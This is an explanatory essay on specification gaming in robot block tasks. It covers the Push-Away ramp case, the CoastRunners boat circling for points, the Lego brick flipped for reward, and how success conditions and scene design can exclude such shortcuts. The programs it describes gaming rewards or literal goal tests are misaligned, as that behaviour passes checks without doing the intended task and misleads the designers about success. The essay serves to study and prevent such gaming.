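# Unintended shortcut solutions in robot block tasks, and how redesigning the task exposes them

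## The ramp task and the terms needed to follow it

Designers of robot tasks often give a program a goal and leave it to work out how the robot should reach it. The program may then find a shortcut solution, which passes the test for success without the behaviour the designers wanted. *Flexible and Efficient Long-Range Planning Through Curious Exploration* (Curtis, Xin and colleagues, 2020) describes a small case in which a simulated robot arm had to move an object out of the arm's reach. The researchers first used a ball and hoped that their planning program would build a ramp and roll the ball down it. The program instead dropped the ball right beside another object, and the ball rolled away. The researchers then replaced the ball with a block with a high coefficient of friction. Now the program sometimes fixed the block to one end of a plank and turned the plank so that it held the block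 out of reach. Once the researchers disabled the fixing action, the program built ramps reliably.

The episode takes up one paragraph of a paper on a search method called the Curious Sample Planner. The paragraph gives no counts, but it records what the researchers had hoped for and what they changed after each surprise. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such cases from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers mostly share these stories as anecdotes and seldom document them formally.

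### The Push-Away task

Curtis and colleagues call the task Push-Away. It is simulated in Bullet, a physics simulator that computes how objects fall, slide and collide. A robot arm with seven joints has two large cubes, a long flat plank and a small target object, which must end up out of reach. The target's shape and material can vary, from a slippery ball to a high-friction cube.

The simulator holds a complete description of the current scene, called the state. It contains three numbers for each object's position and three for its orientation. If the arm can fasten objects together, the state also contains a marker for each pair of objects showing whether they are fastened, so four objects need six markers. The planner has direct access to the simulator, so it can read the exact position of every block and compute what a movement will do.

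Moving a seven-jointed arm takes a long series of small joint movements, and the planner does not choose these one by one. It chooses macro-actions, high-level commands that software converts into joint movements:

- Pick and place takes an object and a new position and orientation for it. The arm picks the object up and puts it there.
- Link rigidly fixes two touching objects together. If the two are not in contact, the command is infeasible.
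- Unlink is the link command applied to a pair that is already fixed together. It removes the bond.

The simulator links two objects by adding a constraint that holds them rigidly together, without any glue or screw in the scene. A ramp can be built without linking. The action makes most sense in another task from the same paper, where the arm must knock a book off a shelf that is too far away to reach with one rod. Linking is always available in that task because the arm has to join two rods end to end to reach the book.

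A planner also needs a test that decides whether a state counts as solved. This test is the success condition, and for Push-Away it takes one line:

G = { s ∈ S : x² + y² > r² }

S is the set of all possible states of the scene, s is a state in S, and G is the set of states that count as solved. x and y are the target's horizontal coordinates, measured from the base of the arm, and r is the arm's reach, the radius within which it can touch objects. By Pythagoras's theorem, x² + y² is the square of the target's horizontal distance from the base, so the inequality holds exactly when that distance is greater than r. For example, if the reach were 1 metre, a target at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 would still be within reach, because 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, which is less than 1. At x = 0.8 and y = 0.7, the sum would be 1.13, so the target would be out of reach and the task would be solved.

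The inequality specifies an outcome but no method, and it includes neither the ramp nor the plank. It has no third coordinate, so height is irrelevant, and a target on the floor beyond r satisfies it just as well as one in the air beyond r. In their verbal description, Curtis and colleagues write of pushing the target away "somehow", but the formula does not include a push.

This is ordinary practice. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate robots, also evaluates physical outcomes and does not compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence, so that different strategies can succeed. Some tasks need a stricter test. In a grilling task in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), the meat must be on the serving plate and the execution history must show that the robot cooked it first. Push-Away has no requirement about history.

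### Planner and policy

*Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) defines planning, in its most general form, as a search for a sequence of states and actions that leads from a start state to a goal state while satisfying constraints. A planner is a program that carries out this search. The planner in the ramp case tries macro-actions in the simulator, with learned components that guide what it tries next. When a state passes the success condition, the chain of macro-actions that led to it is the plan.

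Many task planners rely on a person to list the requirements and effects of each action in advance. Mengers and colleagues give the example of moving a cube from a table into a drawer. The action requires that the drawer is open and the robot is holding the cube, and its effect is that the cube is in the drawer and no longer on the table. Such a planner can only combine effects from its list. If nobody has listed that a ball dropped beside a block will roll away, no plan can use that effect.

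Curtis and colleagues gave their planner no such list. The simulated physics determines the effects of its actions, including effects nobody anticipated. The researchers wanted this freedom because the conditions for something like building a ramp are very hard to write as logical rules, but it also made the dropped-ball shortcut possible.

A policy is a learned rule that picks an action in each state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes such learned behaviour as a mapping from situations to actions, in contrast to a recording of one sequence of movements. Mengers and colleagues point out that a policy acquires its ordering of subgoals during training, inside a simulator or a dataset, and afterwards executes it as learned. (For them this makes reinforcement learning a kind of planning too, in a wide sense of the word. The narrower sense, in which a planner searches afresh for each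 problem, is the useful one for the ramp case.)

The distinction affects what a shortcut is and how to remove it. A planner's shortcut is one plan for one starting arrangement, and if the designer changes the objects or the actions, the planner searches again. A policy that has learned a shortcut tends to repeat it in any state similar to those it was trained on, and removing it usually takes more training. Many of the best-known shortcut cases involve policies, so lessons from the ramp case may not apply to them.

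### Success condition and reward

Policies often come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Unlike a success condition, which is either met or not, a reward can be given at any step and in any amount.

A designer can turn a success condition into a reward. Curtis and colleagues did this for some of the learning methods they compared with their planner, giving a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In many of the problems, these methods never reached the goal, so they had nothing to learn from.

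Because of this difficulty, designers often reward intermediate steps as well, but a program may then collect those rewards without completing the task. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained to maximize the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, but it did not finish the race.

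Push-Away pays no partial credit of this kind. The target is beyond r or it isn't, and a shortcut has to get it there.

### Intended solutions, shortcuts and specification gaming

The intended solution of a task is the route its designers had in mind, in this case the ramp. Whether another route counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted, not on the physics or the inequality, since the dropped ball and the ramp pass the same test. The published description of Push-Away gives dropping a slippery ball against one of the large blocks as an example of a simple solution. The researchers presumably wrote that after watching it happen.

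The wider phenomenon is usually called specification gaming. The definition comes from *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The article's first example from AI is also a block task. The designers of a Lego-stacking experiment wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the program for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which was hard, the program flipped it over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

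Anyone who wanted a stack of Lego would be dissatisfied with that result. Push-Away is less clear, because the ball is out of reach after the drop. This counts as gaming under the definition if the intended outcome was the construction of a ramp, but not if it was an object out of reach.

The terminology has changed slightly since 2020. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, treat specification gaming and reward hacking as the same thing, defined as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The older wording fits a planner better, because a success condition is an objective but need not involve any reward.

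The newer paper adds a useful distinction between two sources of the problem. Sometimes the reward is flawed, as in CoastRunners, and designers usually fix this by revising what earns reward. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment lacks a constraint the designers assumed, so the usual fix is to change the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy, because reward and environment together specify the task.

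Push-Away mostly concerns the environment. Curtis and colleagues changed the target object and later the set of available actions, but they report no change to the inequality. Both changes are task redesign, which means altering the objects, the physics, the available actions or the success condition so that a shortcut no longer works. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so a designer who swaps a ball for a block changes the specification even though the formula stays the same.

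### Why the designers wanted a ramp

The researchers wanted to show that a planner could discover a simple machine. Dropping the ball didn't show this, though it would have been a good and easy solution if distance across the simulated floor had been all that mattered.

For this they needed tasks that are easy to state but take many coordinated steps to solve. Push-Away looked suitable. To build a ramp from the available objects, the arm has to stack the large cubes, set the plank against one end of the stack as an inclined plane, and put the target where it can slide down. Stacking the cubes and placing the plank do not move the target, so x² + y² does not change, and a program that selects only for immediate progress would not favor either step. Another task in the paper is similar. The arm must fill a hanging bucket with five blocks and untie its rope, so that the bucket falls on one end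 of a seesaw and launches a block from the other.

Curtis and colleagues scored each method by the number of macro-actions it tried before reaching the goal, with a limit of ten million. On that measure, a task that can be solved with a single well-placed drop is a poor test of long-range planning.

The ramp also mattered in another of their experiments, which tested whether practice on one task would speed up the planner on a different one. They chose Push-Away and two tower-building tasks because all of them require stacking blocks. As expected, after learning to build towers, the planner tried stacking much more often as a first guess, and this helped it with Push-Away. If the target had still been a ball that rolls away when dropped, Push-Away would not have required stacking, and there would have been no shared skill to carry over.

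## How the planner searches and why it tends to find easy routes first

The Curious Sample Planner starts from one arrangement of the objects and builds up a collection of other arrangements it reaches in simulation. It stops as soon as one of them meets the success condition. A route that can be found in a few tries therefore tends to end the search before the planner finds one that takes more tries.

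### One round of the search

Curtis and colleagues organize the search as a tree. Each node is a state, and each branch is a macro-action that leads from one state to another. At the start, the tree contains only the initial state. The planner then works in rounds:

1. It draws a batch of states from the tree at random. In the first round there is only one state to draw.
2. For each state, a neural network (the action network) proposes a macro-action. Its output is a list of a few dozen numbers, which determine the type of action, the objects involved and, for a placement, the new position and orientation.
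3. Motion-planning software looks for joint movements that carry out the macro-action. If it finds none, for example because the object is out of reach, the macro-action is infeasible.
4. The simulator runs the movements and returns the state that results.
5. Another neural network, the curiosity module, produces a novelty score for the result. Infeasible macro-actions score zero.
6. Both networks train on the batch. The curiosity module becomes better at predicting states like these, which lowers their novelty in later rounds. The action network becomes more likely to propose macro-actions that score high.
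7. The planner adds the more novel states to the tree and updates every state's probability of being drawn.

If the tree now contains a state that meets the success condition, the planner returns the path from the initial state to that state. Otherwise it begins another round.

The probabilities in the last step come from a softmax, which makes each state's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its novelty score. A state that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. To save computation, the planner discards states with low probability, typically the bottom 90 percent of the distribution. It can therefore discard a useful intermediate arrangement whose novelty score is too low.

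The tree matters most for long routes. Once one cube stands on top of the other, the planner can return to that state and try something else without rebuilding the stack. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this can help. Its program, Go-Explore, saves the states it reaches and restores one of them before trying random actions. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only if the object ended up there. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of simulation. A novelty-seeking learner also failed, although it used the same simplified description of the scene as Go-Explore and ran for 50 times as long. Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach each of the four shelves. Some of its solutions threw the object onto the shelf and others set it down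 gently, since the reward did not depend on the method.

### Three measures of novelty

Curtis and colleagues tried three versions of the curiosity module. All three use prediction error as the novelty score, because a neural network usually makes smaller errors on examples that resemble its training data.

- State estimation: the network receives a picture of the scene from above and estimates the underlying state, including the positions of the objects. Its error is large when the scene looks different from earlier ones.
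- Forward dynamics: the network receives a state and an action and predicts the state that will follow. Its error is large when objects interact in a rare or unpredictable way.
- Random network distillation (RND): the network receives a state and predicts the output of a fixed function whose parameters the researchers set at random. Its error is large for states unlike those it has trained on.

The RND score of a state s is the squared distance between two outputs:

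L(s) = ‖H(s) − Φ(s)‖²

Φ is the fixed random function, and H is the network that learns to imitate it. Φ's values only give H something to learn, so that H's remaining error indicates how unfamiliar a state is. Curtis and colleagues had the best results when Φ only shuffled the order of the numbers that describe the scene.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND and first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The imitating network trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more of these examples the training set contained, the smaller the network's error on new images of that digit.

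One purpose of RND is to avoid the noisy-TV problem, a weakness of forward dynamics. A program rewarded for failing to predict what happens next will keep watching a television showing random static forever, because no amount of training makes the static predictable. The output of Φ depends only on the current observation, so it contains no such randomness.

The simulated physics in Push-Away is deterministic, so it produces no truly random noise. But a ball that hits the edge of a block and rolls off is still harder to predict than a cube that stays where the arm puts it, so the forward dynamics measure may steer a search toward the dropped-ball shortcut. RND and state estimation would also give a high score to a ball in an unusual place, at least until the curiosity module had trained on enough similar scenes. Curtis and colleagues do not say which measure they were using when the ball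 first rolled away.

### The goal only stops the search

None of the three scores depends on the success condition. The action network trains on novelty alone, and the main loop uses the success condition only to decide when to stop.

The planner also has no model of what its designers wanted, because its only inputs are the initial state, the success condition and the simulator. None of these includes a preference for ramps. Novelty affects only where the planner searches.

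This differs somewhat from CoastRunners, where training pushed the program toward whatever earned more points. Nothing pushes the block planner toward weak spots in its success condition. It collects unfamiliar scenes until one happens to pass. Such a search can still explore widely without a goal. When Burda and colleagues trained a program on the RND score alone, without the points from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level.

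*Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026) describes a more recent tree search that also works directly with a simulator and uses no hand-tuned cost functions. It found motions in which one robot arm pulled a cube closer with a hook, and a pair of arms moved a cube from one side to the other by throwing and catching it.

Once the Curious Sample Planner has a solution, it does not compare the plan with alternatives or remove unnecessary steps. If the arm moved the plank for no reason on the way to a successful drop, that move remains in the plan.

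### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how strongly this favors an easy shortcut. The numbers below are invented and do not come from the experiments.

Suppose that one try in 20 drops the ball in a way that makes it roll out of reach. On average, the planner then needs 20 tries to find this solution. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

where x is the share of tries that work. Li (2020), in *How Smart Do You Have To Be?*, uses the same formula and happens to choose the same share. With x = 0.05, about 60 random tries give a 95 percent chance of success.

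Now suppose that a ramp needs four placements: one cube in a suitable spot, the other cube on top of it, the plank against the stack, and the target at the top of the plank. Each placement works once in 50 tries. A blind search that starts over after every failure must get all four right in a row, which takes an average of

50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000 tries.

A tree that keeps every partial success needs about 50 tries for each placement:

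50 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 200 tries.

Keeping partial successes cuts the number of tries needed to find the ramp by a factor of more than 30,000, but finding the ramp still takes ten times as many tries as finding the drop.

The difference in averages understates the advantage of the shortcut, because a single successful drop at any point ends the search. Suppose that every try has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a successful drop and a 1 in 50 chance of completing the next step of the ramp. Ignoring the tries that achieve neither, the next useful event is a ramp step with probability

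0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 2/7.

The planner finds the ramp first only if this happens four times in a row. The probability is (2/7)⁴, or about 0.0067, so the planner would return a ramp in roughly one run out of 150. The designers could watch a hundred solutions without seeing a ramp, even though the planner was able to build one.

The planner would be less likely to find a longer shortcut before the ramp. If the shortcut took two steps, each of which also worked once in 50 tries, the planner would find the ramp first in about 19 percent of runs. The designers would then see a mixture of ramps and shortcuts.

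How easily the planner finds a route depends on the number of steps, the precision each step requires, and how often the action network proposes each step. A longer route can therefore be easier to find than a shorter one. For example, a single throw that worked once in 1,000 tries would take five times as long to find as the four-step ramp.

The figure of 200 is optimistic because it holds only if every try continues from the most advanced partial ramp. The planner cannot identify a partial ramp, so it spreads its tries over many unfamiliar states, including some that don't lead to a ramp. Novelty helps because random placements seldom produce a stack, so a stack tends to score high. In the search trees that Curtis and colleagues plotted for a five-block tower, the planner returned to stacked arrangements more often than searches without a novelty score did.

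Li's thesis also gives an idea of how often one lucky action is enough. It uses PHYRE, a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the player adds a ball to a scene to make two other objects touch. PHYRE's designers intended most of the puzzles to be too hard for random search within 100 tries, but random placement still solved 45 percent of them. A simple rule that placed the ball beside one of the two objects, to knock it toward the other, raised this to 50 to 52 percent.

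### How the planner compared with other methods

Curtis and colleagues tested the planner on five tasks: a tower of three blocks, a tower of five blocks, Push-Away, knocking the book off its shelf, and launching a block from the seesaw. They ran each method six times per task and compared the planner with several alternatives:

- The planner without curiosity, which gives every state the same novelty score and picks macro-actions at random.
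- Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT), a standard method in motion planning. It picks a random arrangement, finds the most similar state in its tree and acts from there. Because it cannot calculate which macro-action would lead toward the chosen arrangement, it picks the macro-action at random.
- PPO, which learns a policy and does not keep a tree.
- PPO with the RND score as an additional reward.
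- Hindsight experience replay (HER), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the reward to encourage exploration when successes are rare.

The alternatives sometimes solved the simplest tasks, such as the three-block tower, but the number of macro-actions they needed varied widely. On the harder tasks, they mostly reached the limit of ten million macro-actions without finding a solution. PPO with the novelty reward made progress on a few of these but remained far behind the Curious Sample Planner. Of the three novelty measures, RND performed best on four of the five tasks.

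In another version, the researchers kept the tree and the RND score but replaced the action network with random choices. The planner did slightly worse on four tasks and no worse on the bookshelf task. So most of the advantage seems to come from saving states and returning to the novel ones, which is consistent with the invented calculation.

The comparison is uneven because only the planner can return to any saved state. If the arm pushes a block it needs out of reach, an ordinary reinforcement learning program cannot recover until the scene is reset. To compensate, Curtis and colleagues reset the scene at random, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after each macro-action. They also trained the ordinary PPO policies for 500,000 steps before testing them on six new starting arrangements, whereas the planner searched each problem from scratch. They think reinforcement learning might catch up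 and eventually do better with a very large number of training trials.

Even so, later work confirms that block-building is hard to learn by trial and error. In the 2020 experiments, PPO learned to stack two blocks but not three. Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025), in *BuilderBench*, tested PPO, RND and other learning algorithms on structures of up to four cubes. They simplified the problem by simulating only the gripper and gave a larger reward the closer the cubes came to their target positions. As the structures became harder and used more cubes, none of the algorithms succeeded at all.

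Another limitation of the Push-Away results is that the number of macro-actions doesn't show whether the planner built a ramp or took a shortcut. A low number could mean that the planner was good at building ramps or that it had found something easier. With the invented numbers above, three runs that ended in a drop after 20 tries and three that ended in a ramp after 200 would average 110 tries, which is not typical of either route.

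The paper's supplement lists a small cube as the Push-Away target, so the rolling-ball shortcut probably does not affect the published results. The supplement does not specify whether the link action was available in those runs. If it was, some recorded successes may have been blocks held out on the end of a plank.

### How practice changes the first route found

The easiest route also depends on what the planner has done before. Curtis and colleagues took networks trained on one problem and reused them on another, using the two tower tasks and Push-Away. In separate sets of six runs, they carried over nothing, only the curiosity module, only the action network, or both. They used RND throughout and put five objects in every scene so the same networks would fit all three tasks.

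Carrying over the curiosity module helped slightly when the task stayed the same, but between different tasks it made little difference and sometimes slowed the planner. Carrying over the action network greatly reduced the number of macro-actions on Push-Away and the five-block tower. It did not help with the three-block tower, which the planner solved so quickly that the network had little time to learn. Carrying over both networks worked about as well as carrying over the action network alone.

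On Push-Away, the gain came from more frequent stacking. Curtis and colleagues measured how quickly the planner met the success condition, and do not report how often it built a ramp with and without practice. But changing which actions the planner tries first should also change which solution it finds first.

In the invented example, suppose practice raises the success rate of each ramp placement from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, while the drop still works 1 time in 20. The probability that the next success is a ramp step rather than the drop is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, so the probability that all four ramp steps succeed before the drop does is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Before practice, with the same objects and success condition, it was less than 1 percent.

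Training on one task could also favor a shortcut on another. A network trained on the bookshelf task, where the arm has to join two rods, would probably propose linking more often. On Push-Away, it might then attach the block to the plank before it ever stacked the cubes.

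## Writing the success condition so that it excludes cheap solutions

Because the planner stops at the first state that passes its test, a designer can predict many shortcuts before the first run. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the success condition as a test on the state, with actual numbers in it.
2. List the cheapest physical ways to pass the test. Start with single actions, such as holding the object in place, dropping it, throwing it or fastening it to something.
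3. For each unwanted way, add a clause to the condition or change a dimension of the scene so that it no longer works.

Each change can make a different route the cheapest, so the designer has to go through the list again afterwards.

### Three clauses for a tower

In Block-Stack, the tower-building task from the same paper as Push-Away, the arm has K cubes with edges of length h. Curtis and colleagues count the task as solved when at least one cube is higher than (K − 1)h, is not touching the arm, and stays there stably for at least two seconds.

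With three 5 cm cubes, the threshold is (3 − 1) × 5 = 10 cm. The height must be measured at the cube's centre, because the underside of the third cube is at exactly 10 cm and so does not exceed the threshold. In a finished tower the centres are at 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 cm, so only the top cube passes. A tower of two cubes fails even if the upper one balances on a corner, with its centre at about 9.3 cm.

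If height were the only requirement, the arm could pick up a single cube and hold it at 11 cm. The no-contact clause prevents this. But a cube that the arm has just thrown or dropped may also be above 10 cm for a moment without touching the arm. The two-second clause deals with that case. To stay above the threshold that long, a thrown cube would have to rise for one second and fall for another, which would take it ½ × 9.8 × 1² = 4.9 metres above the threshold.

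Other block tasks have similar clauses. RoboVerse lists three conditions for StackCube, in which a robot puts a red cube on a green one: the red cube must be on top to within half a cube's size, it must be static, and the robot must have let go of it. In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, a robot has to push a block to a target position on a table and keep it there indefinitely.

Curtis and colleagues write that stacking all K blocks is the only feasible way to solve Block-Stack, but the three clauses, taken literally, allow another. The arm could put one cube on top of another, grip the lower one and raise both by 3 cm. The upper cube would then touch only the cube below it, and its centre would be at 10.5 cm. The planner may have been unable to do this, since its pick-and-place action ends with the arm putting the object down. A designer who didn't want to rely on that could tighten the clause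 to forbid the arm from touching anything that supports the raised cube.

### The same clauses in Push-Away

Push-Away has none of these clauses, and adding them would have done little against its two shortcuts.

The no-contact clause would not have stopped either shortcut, because the arm is not touching a ball that has rolled out of reach or a block that rests on the end of a plank. The tighter version would have stopped the plank shortcut only if the arm was still holding the plank, and Curtis and colleagues do not say whether it was.

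The two-second clause would not have stopped either shortcut either. A ball that rolls away is still out of reach two seconds later, and so is a block fixed to a plank. If the clause also required the target to be at rest, the ball would still pass once it stopped rolling, and so would a ball that had come down a ramp.

Here, a height clause would instead require the target to be on the floor. It would reject a block held in the air, but not one fixed to the end of a plank lying flat.

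Ruling out the plank shortcut requires a separate clause, such as "the target is not linked to any other object". This would be easy to write because the state already records links. The arm could still link other objects, for example to make a longer pushing tool. With this clause in place, the arm's next easiest option might be to rest the block loosely on the far end of the plank and slide the plank outward.

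Dropping the ball is harder to exclude, because the ball ends up on the floor beyond r whether it was dropped or sent down a ramp, and no reasonable test on the final state can distinguish the two. The condition would also have to cover how the ball got there, for example by requiring that it slid or rolled down a tilted plank. The planner would still have to find the ramp by itself. But the condition would then reject every other machine the planner might invent, and finding a ramp would be less interesting if nothing else could pass the test.

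### Distances and weights

A designer can also rule out a shortcut by making it physically impossible. In Bookshelf, the task with the two rods, Curtis and colleagues put both the book and the shelf farther away than the combined length of the arm and one rod, so the arm can't poke the book or shake the shelf with a single rod.

The distance also has an upper limit, because two joined rods must be long enough. If d is the distance to the book and L the length of a rod, the design needs approximately

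r + L < d < r + 2L.

For example, if the arm reaches 80 cm and each rod is 40 cm long, the book has to be between 120 and 160 cm away. If the designer chose 130 cm and later switched to an arm that reaches 100 cm, one rod would be enough, and the shortcut would work again even though the success condition hadn't changed.

Launch-Block, the task with the bucket and the seesaw, uses weight in the same way. The goal is to launch the target block into the air above the seesaw's surface. Curtis and colleagues report that, because of the blocks' masses and the seesaw's friction, the falling bucket must contain all five blocks to launch the target. With a lighter target or less friction, four might be enough, and the planner would probably find that shorter plan first.

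The weights exclude only plans that use too few blocks. A designer would also have to consider whether the gripper could press down on the near end of the seesaw or pick up the target. Curtis and colleagues write that the robot can launch the block only by filling the bucket and detaching the rope, but they do not explain what prevents these alternatives, though the arm may have been too far away.

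Using distances and weights to rule out a shortcut keeps the success condition short, and the simulator enforces them automatically. But they are less visible than a clause in the success condition, so someone who later changes the arm or the blocks may not notice that a distance or weight was chosen to exclude a shortcut.

### Where the gripper has to be at the end

BuilderBench, the block-building benchmark, specifies a structure by the positions of its cubes' centres. Ghugare and colleagues tell the agent that all cubes with a target must be at their targets and "remain there stably". This condition excludes a cube that passes through its target while falling, or one that topples soon after the agent places it. It doesn't exclude a cube held in place by the gripper, because a held cube is stable too.

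For this reason it helps that a task can also give the gripper a target. In one example, the agent has to build a tower of three 4 cm cubes, with the centre of the top cube 10 cm above the ground. The gripper's target is 15 cm to the side of the tower and 25 cm above the ground. The straight-line distance from there to the centre of the top cube is

√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 cm,

so a gripper at its target can't be holding the cube. The requirement costs an honest builder nothing, because the pick-and-place command ends by moving the arm back to that same point. ManiSkill's *External Benchmarks/Tasks* describes a similar rule for a set of household tasks. Placing an object counts only if the object is within 15 cm of its goal and the end of the arm has returned to its rest position.

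BuilderBench's overhang task has another safeguard. It provides five cubes but gives targets for only three. One of those three has to stick out so far that it would fall without a counterweight, and the agent must work out where to put the two remaining cubes so that the structure balances. The shortcut is to hold the overhanging cube in place with the gripper. Ghugare and colleagues therefore gave a target to an extra cube to "distract" the agent, as they put it, by giving the gripper another cube to place. This safeguard is weak if the agent can place the extra cube first and then hold the overhanging one. A target for the gripper itself, away from the structure, would be more reliable.

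A test's tolerance can also allow shortcut solutions. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ghugare and colleagues count a cube as correctly placed if it is less than 2 cm, or half a cube's width, from its target. One task is to place four cubes at equal distances from a central point, one in each compass direction. The targets are so close together that the cubes would overlap in their default orientation, so the intended solution is to rotate each cube by 45 degrees.

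Four unrotated cubes fit if each centre is at least 4 cm from the central point, while rotated cubes fit from about 2.8 cm. The targets must be between these two distances, so moving each cube outward by at most 1.2 cm would make room for all four without rotation. If this task uses the 2 cm tolerance, the agent can pass without solving the packing problem. A tolerance of 0.5 cm would prevent this if the targets are near the lower limit.

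### A goal image without depth

Some planners judge success from a picture, which makes the easiest solutions harder to predict. In *Recognising Affordances in Predicted Futures*, Arnold, Kuroishi and colleagues (2022) built a planner for a simulated arm that can grasp, place and turn objects. The planner uses neural networks to list the actions that the current scene makes possible, called affordances, and to predict what the scene would look like from above after each one. The predicted images show color and depth, which is the distance of each point from the camera.

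The user gives the planner a small goal image, for example of a cup on a block. The planner compares it with every patch of the same size in the predicted image and keeps the smallest difference:

L = min over all patches of MSE(goal image, patch)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixel values. For an ordinary goal, the planner picks the plan with the smallest L, because a small L means that some part of the predicted scene closely resembles the goal image. The user can also give a negative goal, which shows something that should disappear, and the planner then picks the plan with the largest L.

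Lifting a ball is an easy way to eliminate it, because a lifted ball is closer to the camera, which changes its depth values and makes it look bigger. It no longer matches the goal image, although it is still in the gripper. Arnold and colleagues therefore ignored depth when they evaluated negative goals. They kept the color image, in which a lifted ball looks somewhat bigger but otherwise much the same.

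With depth excluded, the planner found other ways to remove or hide objects. In one task it set up an unstable block as a slope, and the ball rolled off. In another it put a cup on a block and then lifted the block, which threw the cup off. In a third, a cup stood in the way of grasping the ball, and the planner covered the ball with a long block, which hid it from the camera without moving it. Arnold and colleagues present this as a solution, which is reasonable if the goal is to get the ball out of view. If the goal were to get it off the table, the success condition would have to test the ball's position.

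### The Lego brick

The program that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it is often cited as an example of a badly written goal, but the original paper describes a different mistake. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained policies for a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They first rewarded only a finished stack, and the policies learned nothing because random movements almost never produce one.

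The researchers then added rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the policy receives one of these amounts at each of the 150 time steps in an attempt:

- 0.125 if the fingertips are close to the first brick
- 0.25 if the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 if the bricks are stacked

The second reward is for grasping, and the researchers set its height threshold at 3 cm because the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. While designing the rewards, however, they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the policy learned to flip the brick over.

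Popov and colleagues do not say which point on the brick was measured. Krakovna and colleagues, describing the same experiment, say it was the bottom face, which would explain why flipping the brick was rewarded. If a brick is 4 cm tall, its bottom face is at 0 cm when the brick is upright and at 4 cm when it is upside down, so a flipped brick would pass a 3 cm height test while still on the table. The brick's centre is at 2 cm either way, so flipping would not help if the test measured the centre instead.

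The paper does not describe the correction in detail. The published grasping reward uses the brick's height above the table, and the other rewards use a point near the middle of the brick.

In a second failure, some policies held on to the brick and never stacked it, because they would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the most detailed version of the reward, the reward for holding the brick rises from 0.25 toward 0.5 as the brick approaches its place on the other one. Holding it there for all 150 steps would earn at most 75, so a total above 100 requires a stack. Policies trained with this reward learned the full task.

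### Flawed steps and flawed outcomes

Krakovna and colleagues present the Lego case as a failure to specify the final outcome. They suggest requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face be aligned with the blue block's top face. These conditions would make sense if height had been the whole goal. But in the experiment, the test for a finished stack was separate from the grasping reward, and a flipped brick on the table failed that test.

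A designer can notice an error in the stepwise reward more easily than an error in the final test. If only the stepwise reward is wrong, the policy collects reward without completing the task, and the success rate stays at zero. The success rate looks excellent when the final test is wrong, because the test counts failures as successes. In Push-Away, for example, a dropped ball would count as an ordinary success.

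A designer can rewrite a stepwise reward so that partial progress never earns more reward than finishing. Krakovna and colleagues mention potential-based rewards, a family of rewards that does not change which behavior is best. These give each state a score and reward changes in the score, so a program that leaves a state loses whatever it gained by entering it. Going in circles, as the boat in CoastRunners does, then earns nothing overall.

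Another option is to do without stepwise rewards. Popov and colleagues also started some attempts partway through the task, in states that an already trained policy had passed through. New policies could then reach a finished stack by trial and error, and they learned the task in about a million time steps with a reward only for the finished stack. This prevents policies from collecting partial rewards, but it requires a demonstrator or a policy that can already do the task, and it does not fix a flawed final test.

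### How clauses exclude good solutions

A clause that stops a cheat in one task can make another task impossible. In Launch-Block, the target block is supposed to fly up and come back down. If Curtis and colleagues had copied the two-second clause from Block-Stack, the seesaw would have had to throw the block almost five metres high.

The no-contact clause has the same problem. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, describe a BuilderBench task with two cubes whose targets are one above the other in mid-air. The correct solution is to stack the cubes, grip them together and hold them at the targets. Nearly the same behavior would defeat the purpose of Block-Stack. This is also why gripper targets should be optional. CausalWorld's *Task distributions*, which describes another set of simulated block tasks, includes one in which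 the robot has to hold a block in the air, so a general ban on contact would exclude the intended solution there too.

A harmless-looking clause about orientation can rule out the only solution. BuilderBench's T-Block task asks for two 4 cm cubes side by side on top of a single cube. The centres of the upper cubes are 2 cm to either side of the middle, exactly above the edges of the lower cube, so they tip off. If the agent rotates the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners extend 2.8 cm from the middle, and both upper cubes have enough support. The agent is free to do this because the task specifies only positions. Adding "all cubes face forward" to get a neater T would make the task unsolvable.

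A more detailed condition can also give away the answer. In one of Arnold and colleagues' tasks, the planner had to move a block before safely putting a cup on it. The researchers made the goal image with the block in its original position, because the perspective in a picture of the finished scene would have revealed where the block should go.

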